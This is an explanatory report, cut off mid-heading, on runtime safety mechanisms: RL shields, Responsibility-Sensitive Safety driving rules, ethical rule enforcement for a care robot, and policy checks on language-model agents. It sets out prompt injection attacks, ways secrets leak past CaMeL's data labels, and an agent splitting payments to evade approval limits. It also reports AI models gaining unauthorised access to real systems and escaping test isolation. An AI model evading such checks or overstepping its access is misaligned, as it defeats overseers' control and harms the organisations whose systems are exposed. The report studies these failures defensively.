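A shield can help an agent learn faster, because the agent spends less time on disasters. Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded agents in two small grid worlds, averaging five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in, while the unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. In the other, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an opponent on patrol. The shielded agent soon learned to do this, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

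In both worlds, an accident also ended the agent's chance of a reward, so acting safely helped it succeed. Könighofer and colleagues report the same pattern in several other papers. When unsafe actions bring more reward, as in the gravity task, a shield reduces the reward because its purpose is to block those actions.

Changing the shield during training can also make the agent perform worse. Brorholt and colleagues saw rewards drop in three of their five tasks when the software updated the shield, because the agent had different actions available and had to adapt. In the gravity task, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced unsafe episodes from 8.2% to zero, but the reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. In a task where the agent had to get around a predator, more frequent updates made both safety and reward worse.

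### Large state spaces

The biggest practical obstacle is the size of the environment model. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, criticise existing shielding methods for causing extreme learning delays, needing extensive human effort in modelling or requiring computation in advance. Pranger and Könighofer's software removes some of the work by generating the model automatically, but only for their own family of grid worlds. It also has to list every state, which limits it to small problems.

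Engineers can reduce the computation in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to limit how far the shield looks ahead. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for 31 Atari games, for which they wrote 43 safety properties. According to Könighofer and colleagues, this produced the safest Atari agents available at the time. But a shield with a limited lookahead can miss a danger that appears late, as happened in crossroads.

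Another option is to analyse only the next few decisions, while the system is running. This avoids storing a huge table, but nobody can guarantee that the analysis will finish in time. This option therefore suits a warehouse robot, which can stop and wait, better than a car in traffic.

Vehicles and robots also move continuously, without separate levels like the tank's. Könighofer and colleagues explain that no general algorithm can work out exactly which actions are safe for such systems. Practical methods handle only simple physics or forbid more actions than necessary. Engineers can also write a rule for one recurring situation using a few measurable quantities. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, has such a rule for the distance between cars.

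## A driving rule that defines blame: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules written as formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They claim that a car obeying the rules will never cause a crash, although other drivers may still crash into it.

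The model is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone fails to yield.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

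Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an alternative to judging a car's safety by miles driven. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. Similarly, a simulator that correctly predicts one version's accident rate may be wrong about the next, because the new version confuses human drivers by doing something odd that nobody thought to simulate.

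### The safe following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The symbols are:

- d, the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead, in metres
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
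- b_min, the least it will brake afterwards
- b_max, the hardest the front car will brake.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, in which it is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The required gap is then 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 82.7 and the required gap to about 42 metres.

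When the gap is smaller than d, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make what the model calls a proper response. It may accelerate by at most a until ρ has passed, and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A rear car that does this provably never hits the front car, because when the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the response to work. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again.

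RSS uses a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the direction that became unsafe last determines the response. If a car drifts towards its neighbour on a highway, it has to stop drifting, but neither car has to brake just because they are side by side.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove the rule for following another car. They also generated monitors that compare the cars' measured movements with the model, so software can detect at run time when the proof no longer applies.

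### Limiting a planner without inspecting it

The rules restrict how a car moves, regardless of how its software chooses the movement. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to use this. An ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, drives while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, a switch gives control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. The switch returns control to the planner once the gap is safe by some margin. The proof covers only the simple controller and the switching conditions.

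Engineers can therefore retrain the planner without repeating the proof, as they can with a shield computed from a model. RSS does not need the shield's large table of states, because the car applies a formula to each of the other cars separately. It then obeys the strictest resulting limit, so ten other cars require ten calculations.

This works only because the rules never require conflicting actions from a car. If drivers also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

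Some changes to the car do affect the guarantee. Worn brakes can make the assumed b_min too high, and an update that slows detection increases ρ. In the example above, doubling ρ to one second raises the safe gap from 83 metres to 111. A car that still kept 83 metres would be 28 metres short in the worst case, even though its planner had not changed.

### Choosing the numbers

| Assumptions at 30 m/s | Safe gap |
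|---|---|
| As in the first example | 83 m |
| Own car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 42 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 139 m |

The proof does not cover a front car that brakes harder than b_max, so whoever sets b_max decides how many such cases to accept. A very high value would cover almost every car, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If cars are five metres long, a lane with 83-metre gaps carries about 1,200 cars an hour at this speed, and one with 42-metre gaps carries about 2,300. The gap can be calculated for any value of b_max, but choosing the value requires a judgement about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

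Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for human drivers. Leaving the decision entirely to companies would be odd, since other road users bear part of the risk. In research, developers choose the values themselves. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic prediction model, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and estimates braking limits from recorded driving, partly to avoid excessive caution. These estimates reflect how hard people usually brake, and people may be able to brake much harder in an emergency.

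The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2022) has published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. It lists the foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in a safety model, whether or not they use RSS. A companion document, 3321, describes how to find suitable values, which leaves much of the choice to developers. According to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

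The 2022 standard is still active. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported that an approved draft of an amendment, 2846a, was on sale and that formal publication was planned for the summer. The amendment covers more scenarios and road users.

### Tests of the model

Koopman, Osyk and Weast checked the distance formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They confirmed it for common situations but found that it can miss a collision when the rear car has the better brakes. The formula compares only where the cars stop, and the rear car may hit the front one before either has stopped. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and employed Weast, funded the project.

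For example, suppose both cars again drive at 30 m/s, but the rear one brakes at 8 m/s² and the front one at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a negative number and so permits a gap of zero, but the rear car needs about 2.4 metres because it may still be accelerating for half a second while the front car slows down. The proofs still hold, because they assume that b_min is smaller than b_max. But a developer who enters realistic values for a heavy truck ahead could break that assumption without noticing. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula.

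Koopman and colleagues also calculated safe gaps at 25 m/s for many combinations of brakes and road surfaces. The results ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent braking behind one with very little, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with good grip. No single gap suits all of these conditions, so they propose dividing the conditions into narrow ranges, such as dry level road or icy hill, and proving safety separately for the worst case in each. The car can then follow closely on a dry road, but it has to identify which range it is in, which it cannot do with certainty.

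*The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several safety designs in simulation by introducing faults into the driving software. The RSS design could not keep the car in service in either of the tests where an object stayed in front of the car. Its interventions also required braking at 8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. A rival design with three separate channels needed such hard braking in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s. The rival design's developers made this comparison, but it illustrates the drawback of a rule that relies mainly on braking.

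*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a similar system, which combined a learned planner with a rule-based fallback other than RSS. In simulation, the fallback reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but overly passive driving increased by 29.5%.

### Current use

Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) names RSS as one of two safety frameworks behind Mobileye Drive, its self-driving system. The other includes an independent "guardian" layer that checks each driving decision. Mobileye (2026) says its system accounts for more than 60% of valid German permits for testing cars that can drive without human supervision under set conditions. It also plans to open its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027. RSS is therefore in practical use, but these figures do not measure how many crashes it prevents.

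*eRSS-RAMP* (2024), a paper from outside Mobileye, describes an open-source RSS library that its developers have connected to the CARLA driving simulator and Baidu's Apollo driving software. Other researchers use RSS to restrict the actions of reinforcement-learning agents during training and testing.

Researchers also use the model to assign blame after simulated crashes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a conflict with a reference driver in place of the tested car. RSS is one of three reference drivers, and using all three shows whether the verdict depends on the choice of driver.

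### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. A car can therefore hit someone and still satisfy the model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red crossing light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

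At 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 and b_min = 6 m/s², a car may need 31 metres to stop, so it could hit a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead and still comply with the rules. Many human drivers would slow down earlier if the pedestrian were a small child. Koopman and colleagues similarly point out that a driver who sees a ball roll into the street should expect a child behind it.

Under RSS, a crash can occur without any of the colliding cars being responsible. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the following car may be unable to stop in time. Under RSS, the following car is not to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this because guarding against a hidden stationary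 car would require a gap of about 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with braking at 10 m/s², and people commonly drive closer than that.

More broadly, they reply that no car can be guaranteed never to crash. On a busy highway, a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from driving into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. They prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules, but *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect this of all drivers at all times.

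The fifth rule answers the objection better because it requires a car to compensate for other people's mistakes where it can. A car with right of way can't simply drive into someone who failed to yield. However, the formal version covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision completely, so it does not require a car to brake to make an unavoidable impact less severe, even though slowing from 50 km/h to 20 km/h could save a pedestrian's life.

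Defining blame is still useful because courts and insurers need to assign it, and engineers can control their own car's conduct much better than anyone else's. But a regulator who wants to know whether a fleet reduces deaths must also count deaths.

### What the car perceives

The proof assumes that the software has the correct positions and speeds of other road users. If the cameras miss a car, the software may calculate a safe gap to the wrong vehicle and never begin the proper response.

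Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer this with redundancy. Three separately built sensing systems, using different technologies, each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, and raises a dangerous false alarm with probability at most p, the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most

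6·c·p²,

where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would if their errors were independent. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target of one in a billion. Engineers could then test each system on about 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

The weak point is c, because heavy snow or an unusual vehicle could confuse several systems at once, even though cameras and radar fail for different reasons. If two systems failed together 100 times as often as independence implies, the bound would rise to 60 times the target. Each pair would still fail together only about once in 100 million hours, so 100,000 hours of testing would almost certainly include no joint failures. The smaller data set is therefore enough only if engineers have another reason to believe the errors are nearly independent.

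### Duties without a formula

RSS covers only the duties that someone has formalised. Its rule about limited visibility might make a car slow down beside a stopped school bus, but none of the five rules requires it to wait until the bus's signals turn off. A car could therefore follow RSS and still commit the violations that led to Waymo's recall.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the model to junctions, traffic lights, car parks, pedestrians and hidden objects. Engineers could also add a rule for school buses if the car can recognise the bus's signals. But each new rule must be compatible with the existing ones, or a car may again be unable to obey them all.

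Software may also implement only part of the published model. According to *eRSS-RAMP*, the open-source library concentrated on the minimum distances ahead and to the side. A developer who relies on such an implementation needs another way to enforce the rules on right of way and limited visibility.

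## Checking each action against written rules: robots and language-model agents

A care robot should keep a patient's medical data from unauthorised visitors and should not wake people without good reason. Many duties like these don't reduce to a formula, as a safe following distance does, but engineers can still write them as if-then rules and have software apply them while the robot works. Developers of language-model agents use similar rules, but an agent that writes its own code can do far more than a robot with a short list of abilities.

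### Rules for a care robot

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe SLEEC@run.time, which enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default duty followed by exceptions in a fixed order. One of the robot's nine rules applies at mealtimes:

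- If the patient is not ready to eat, remind them.
- Unless they are asleep, in which case wake them gently within five minutes or else alert a nurse.
- Unless they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform a nurse.
- Unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert a nurse.

The software goes down the list until it reaches a condition that is false, and the robot must then perform the duty just before that point. In symbols, duty Oᵢ applies when

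C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁,

meaning that every condition up to Cᵢ is true and the next one is false. For a patient who is not ready to eat, this gives:

| Asleep? | In REM sleep? | At risk of hypoglycaemia? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Remind the patient |
| No | No | Yes | Remind the patient |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Wake the patient; alert a nurse after five minutes |
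| Yes | Yes | No | Let the patient sleep; inform a nurse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert a nurse |

The second row looks like a mistake. An awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia gets a reminder to eat, which may help, but no nurse is told about the risk. The exception for hypoglycaemia comes last, so it applies only if the patient is also in REM sleep. Discussing a similar rule for exercise sessions, De Sanctis and colleagues say the robot's ordinary software should handle severe physical problems, so a real robot might have another safeguard. Still, four experts on SLEEC rules had reviewed the rule set and generally judged it correct.

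A rule's conditions are also only proxies for what its writers care about. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026), by the same researchers, uses a rule for a firefighting drone. The drone sounds an alarm when its operator starts the camera, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home. If the temperature is also above 35 °C, neither duty applies, because the heat suggests a fire. A hot summer afternoon could produce the same reading without a fire, and the drone would then have no duty to fly home when a person is nearby.

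### How the robot's software applies the rules

SLEEC@run.time runs alongside the robot's own control software and works in four steps:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use. A room at 26 °C or above, for example, counts as too warm.
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer works out which duties now apply.
3. A third component translates these duties into tasks that the robot can perform.
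4. The robot's control software carries out these tasks in place of whatever it had planned.

The enforcer can therefore override a planned action, but unlike a shield, it does not inspect every action. If the robot plans something harmful in a situation that no rule covers, the enforcer does nothing. It also relies on the robot to carry out the duty.

The rules are in a separate file on a server, so people can upload a new version while the robot is running without changing the rest of the software. This is useful for a robot that moves to a new ward or serves patients with different preferences. Before uploading new rules, the designers check them for conflicts, such as duties to open and close the same door at once. The evaluation covered correctness, speed and scale, but did not include changing the rules during a task.

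To test the software, De Sanctis and colleagues fed it 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions in place of sensor readings. It chose the expected duties every time. This is good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, a test in which an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia got only a reminder would have counted as a success.

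The system took 76.1 milliseconds on average to respond to a change, and never more than 104. That is fast enough for serving meals, although a car at 30 m/s would travel 2.3 metres in the average time. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds of the response time. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth is unlikely to matter soon, because a set about as large as the biggest published one considered, with 39 rules, took about 15 milliseconds.

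The researchers also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot. This prototype does not yet support time limits on duties, although the rule language does. Without them, a robot following the mealtime rule will not alert a nurse when a patient fails to wake up within five minutes.

### Judging an action by what came before it

For agents built on language models, an action that is harmless alone may be harmful after another one. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function that software evaluates before each step:

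π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

The result is the probability that the agent's proposed step, s*, would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, and P is the path of steps it has completed. Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have opened which confidential data.

Suppose that a customer-service agent may read customer files and send email, but must not send email outside the company after reading a file.

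| Steps so far | Proposed step | Fixed permission list | Policy on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Read a customer file | Allow | Allow |
| None | Email someone outside | Allow | Allow |
| Read a customer file | Email a colleague | Allow | Allow |
| Read a customer file | Email someone outside | Allow | Block |

A fixed permission list cannot produce the result in the last row, because its decisions depend only on the agent's identity and the type of action proposed. The company could withdraw permission for outside email, but then the agent could not contact customers.

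A prompt can describe the rule exactly but cannot enforce it. The agent may also encounter a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, file or email. AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, tests agents against such attacks during office tasks. *ATrust* (2026) reports that repeating the user's request in the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o only from 46.7% to 35.8%. Some newer models resist much better, but attacks on Kimi-K2.5 still succeeded 8.3% of the time without any defence.

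Policies on paths can be checked quickly because the software can keep a few facts about the path, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has opened, instead of rereading every step. If the agent has opened a customer file with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale of 5, a proposed outside email scores 0.6. The company decides at which scores the step proceeds, waits for human approval or is blocked.

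Some violations involve several agents. In one example, a bank keeps its advisers and traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only software that monitors both can detect the problem. This is why the function includes Σ.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as

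v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would block. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it overstates the risk if all ten respond to the same feature of the action. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) instead takes the strictest of several verdicts: permit, review or deny. Under this rule, mild concerns never add up to a denial, even when perhaps they should.

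Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and two of them are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. They acknowledge that the scores are severity ratings, not measured probabilities, so a threshold of 0.6 has no known relation to how often violations occur. They also warn that a large number of agents may request more approvals than people can meaningfully review.

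### AgentSpec: a rule for each risky action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents and tests a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The introductory example is a rule that applies before any bank transfer and, if the recipient is not a verified family member, asks the user to confirm the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider. The software checks its rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

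In one test, an agent that writes code received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two of the categories, but Wang and colleagues found that those programs did not contain the relevant fault. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining programs. Most of the other unflagged programs were in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only three of 25. A program with such a vulnerability may reveal a secret without using any forbidden command, for example through its timing. People who inspected the flagged programs judged about one in six harmless and let them run.

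A second test used a robot arm in household tasks. Without rules, the robot carried out 79% of the instructions that risked breaking or dropping something and 29% of those that risked a fire. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a third test, the rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

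The checks took a few milliseconds, while the average coding task took 25 seconds.

One rule prevented 96 hazards by allowing the robot to pour liquids only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. A list of permitted objects is safer than a list of forbidden ones when the surroundings change. For example, it stops the robot from pouring water on a new device that nobody has forbidden yet. However, the robot will also refuse to water a new type of plant until somebody adds it to the list.

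Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. The rules caught 87% of the risky programs, but they sometimes protected only the files named in the examples and not similar ones. Given a vague instruction to avoid unsafe pouring, the model banned pouring altogether. For cars, it wrote a rule that required a sudden stop whenever an obstacle came within five metres. Newer models would probably write better rules, but a vague requirement would still not specify exactly what to forbid.

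### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A rule that bans outside email after the agent has read a customer file also blocks an unrelated message to a supplier. To allow that message safely, the software must check whether any of the message's content came from the file. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of data comes from. It also prevents the agent from taking new instructions from text in emails and files.

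*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a design in which one language model reads the user's request and writes a program for the task, without directly reading any untrusted text. When the program needs information from such text, a second model reads it and returns a value, such as a date. This second model cannot use tools, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot make it send money. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs.

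Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. It completed 67% of tasks with one language model and 71% with another when the label checks were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. In the runs they report that included attacks, five of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them.

Separating the two models therefore stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The label checks stopped the few that remained but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. In about two thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. The label checks matter more if attackers choose their targets, because attackers can then concentrate on tasks where the program already uses the tool they need.

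These results come from researchers who built a competing system, and with only 16 tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way. But TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules in the programming language Haskell, showed a similar loss, completing fewer Slack tasks once its policies were on.

| System and test | Completed without the checks | Completed with the checks |
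|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| CaMeL, banking with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, banking with MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack tasks | 71.4% | 38.1% |

AgentSpec's percentages are not directly comparable with the others because the tasks and the kinds of rules differ. Its rules forbid particular dangerous actions and do not affect most safe tasks. CaMeL and TypeGuard restrict where data may go, but many useful tasks require untrusted data to influence a sensitive action. For example, if a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, the account number has to come from the website.

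### Leaks in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to get past CaMeL's labels. In one, a program starts with a variable set to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when a secret leads the program to change it, so if the balance is high, the variable stays public and the program may email it to an attacker. A monitor watching a single run can easily miss this kind of leak because it comes from a change the program did not make.

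The second leak comes from software outside the interpreter that reruns the program after a failure. The checks can block or allow an attempt depending on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about it. Twenty such facts are enough to identify a number between one and a million. This leak can occur even though every action passes through the interpreter.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, runs the whole process inside an interpreter. They proved mathematically that the interpreter tracks these influences, though the proof allows small leaks, such as information revealed by whether a program finishes. The agent first tests its program in an artificial world to avoid repeated attempts on real data.

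### Recovering the lost tasks

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL because its program can make exceptions. Before the agent sees any outside data, the program can approve a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular use, such as an account number for one payment. An attacker's text cannot add an exception later.

With all checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, about twice CaMeL's share. The comparison somewhat favours Randori because it implements only some of CaMeL's policies. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three language models. When Garby and colleagues removed the exceptions, the share of completed tasks fell by about 10 to 13 percentage points for the two models they tested.

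Other systems from 2026 also try to narrow the permissions. In one case from *APEX* (2026), a user asks an agent to adjust the rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The notice announces an increase of €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to redirect a payment to another account. The system lets the notice supply only the amount of the increase and takes the account number from the bank's records. The attacker could still change the amount, but not the recipient.

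*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds human approval for some actions that the software would otherwise refuse. In tests with simulated approvals, its checks reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points. Simulated approvals do not show how carefully real people would check each request, and people can make mistakes, as Waymo's remote worker in Austin did when answering a yes-or-no question.

### Harm that the rules allow

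Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file with a false payment request, and the agent follows the user's instruction exactly. Tracking data can stop this only by refusing all payments based on files, including genuine ones. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers also exclude such cases from the threats it is meant to handle.

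Attackers can also influence an agent without giving it any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. For example, a user might ask for the best-reviewed hotel under $200 when an attacker has planted fake reviews. The agent has to read the reviews to do its job, and booking a hotel is a permitted action, so every label may be correct even though the agent chooses the wrong hotel.

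Harm can also occur without an attacker. Kaul and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to issue refunds up to a limit. A refund below the limit may still need a manager's approval, or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. The company can write rules for both cases, but only if someone anticipates them.

An agent that learns may also discover gaps in the rules. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $1,000. If the agent's training rewards finished tasks, it may learn to split an $1,800 payment into two of $900 to avoid waiting for approval. A policy that adds up the agent's payments so far would catch this, but the agent may then find another gap. Kaptein and colleagues consider deliberate evasion unlikely for current agents, but concede that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own policy scores could learn it.

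*Think Before You Act* argues that agents should reason about the rules before acting. It draws on psychological research showing that people who have accepted a rule tend to follow it in new situations, while people who only fear punishment may stop when nobody is watching. A language model that understands why a company limits refunds might notice a problem that no rule mentions. But the paper concedes that language models don't absorb rules as people do, that they can give different verdicts on the same question, and that attackers can manipulate their reasoning. The two methods can work together, with software blocking the actions that people can specify and the model using judgement about the rest.

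### When the boundary is missing

Rules on actions work only if every action goes through the software that checks it. Kaptein and colleagues say they assume this about the system's architecture and have not proved it. An agent that can run code may start another program or contact a service directly, so they recommend restricting code execution in high-risk uses or confining it to a controlled environment.

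The environment itself can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 9 September Anthropic revealed a fourth case, which its first search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million found no others.

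As Anthropic explained in its September assessment, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. The testers were relying on isolation to prevent harm, so without it, little except the models' own judgement could keep them from harming real systems.

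Isolation can fail in other ways. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In a UK AI Security Institute test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. Because the test required a connection, the testers would have needed limits on what the model could do with it, rather than better isolation.

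The misconfiguration would have been easier to catch. Before each test, a simple program inside the environment could try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if the connection succeeded. Testers could also put a separate barrier on the network that allows connections only to listed test machines, so that one wrong setting alone would not expose real systems.

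## Making bad outcomes unreachable: the Social Responsibility Stack

Checking each action against written rules can miss harm that builds up over many acceptable steps. An agency may cut its review staff slightly every year, each time for a good reason, until nobody is left to correct its software. Otman Basir, an engineering researcher at the University of Waterloo, designed the Social Responsibility Stack to prevent this kind of harm.

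Basir's claims about the Social Responsibility Stack grew stronger between the two papers that describe it. In December 2025, he combined several familiar methods, including penalties in training and audits after release, and offered no formal guarantee. In January 2026, he argued that a system is responsible only if no permitted sequence of events can lead to a forbidden condition, and that neither objectives nor later oversight can guarantee this.

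### Six layers

The December 2025 version has six layers:

1. Value grounding: people turn values such as fairness into measurements and limits.
2. Impact modelling: designers work out how users and institutions may change in response to the system.
3. Design-time safeguards: engineers build the limits into the model, its data and its interface.
4. Behavioural feedback: software tracks how people use the system, for example how often they accept its advice without checking it.
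5. Social auditing: software compares measurements with the limits during operation and triggers corrections.
6. Governance: a board approves the limits, hears from a council of affected people and can order a return to an earlier version.

The safeguards in the third layer vary in strength. A penalty can lose out to a large enough gain elsewhere. Projection is stricter, because it replaces a forbidden result with a permitted one. Suppose an agency lets its software close at most 20% of cases without an interview, and a new version would close 26%. Projection brings the figure back to 20%. In symbols,

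θ ← Π_C(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters or outputs and Π_C moves them into the permitted set C. This is easy for a single percentage. It is much harder for a limit on error rates in a neural network, because nobody has a simple description of which parameter values comply.

An uncertainty gate lets the software handle a case only if the software's measured uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the gate sends the case to a human reviewer or a safe fallback. When it relies on human review, the gate protects people only while reviewers have time to examine the cases.

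Basir describes the arrangement as a safety envelope based on monitoring and intervention, and "not a claim of formal invariance guarantees under all disturbances". When a measurement crosses its limit, the system should choose the smallest correction that brings it back within the limit. The envelope therefore permits some violations but is meant to keep them short.

### How a welfare office could lose its reviewers

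The January 2026 paper explains why Basir came to want more than this. In one of its examples, a public agency introduces a model that gives each case a risk score, for instance to decide which welfare claims need investigation. An officer sees the score with a short explanation and a recommendation. Officially the score is only advice. The office then changes gradually:

1. Officers follow the score more often, because this is faster and their supervisors accept it.
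2. The agency writes score thresholds into its procedures.
3. Managers see that officers rarely override the score, conclude that it is reliable and move review staff to other work.
4. The agency retrains the model on its own records, which reflect whom earlier scores led officers to investigate.

Each step has a sensible reason and breaks no rule. The model's accuracy and measured fairness may look good throughout. By the end, claimants still have a right of appeal, but nobody at the agency has time to hear appeals.

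In the third step, a low override rate could mean that the model has improved or that officers have stopped checking it. Managers who look only at the rate can't tell which, and if officers have stopped checking, cutting reviewers removes the people most likely to notice.

The example is hypothetical. Basir supports it with research on organisational accidents and public-sector software but documents no agency that went through all the steps. The example therefore shows how such a failure could happen, but not how often it does.

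### Petri nets

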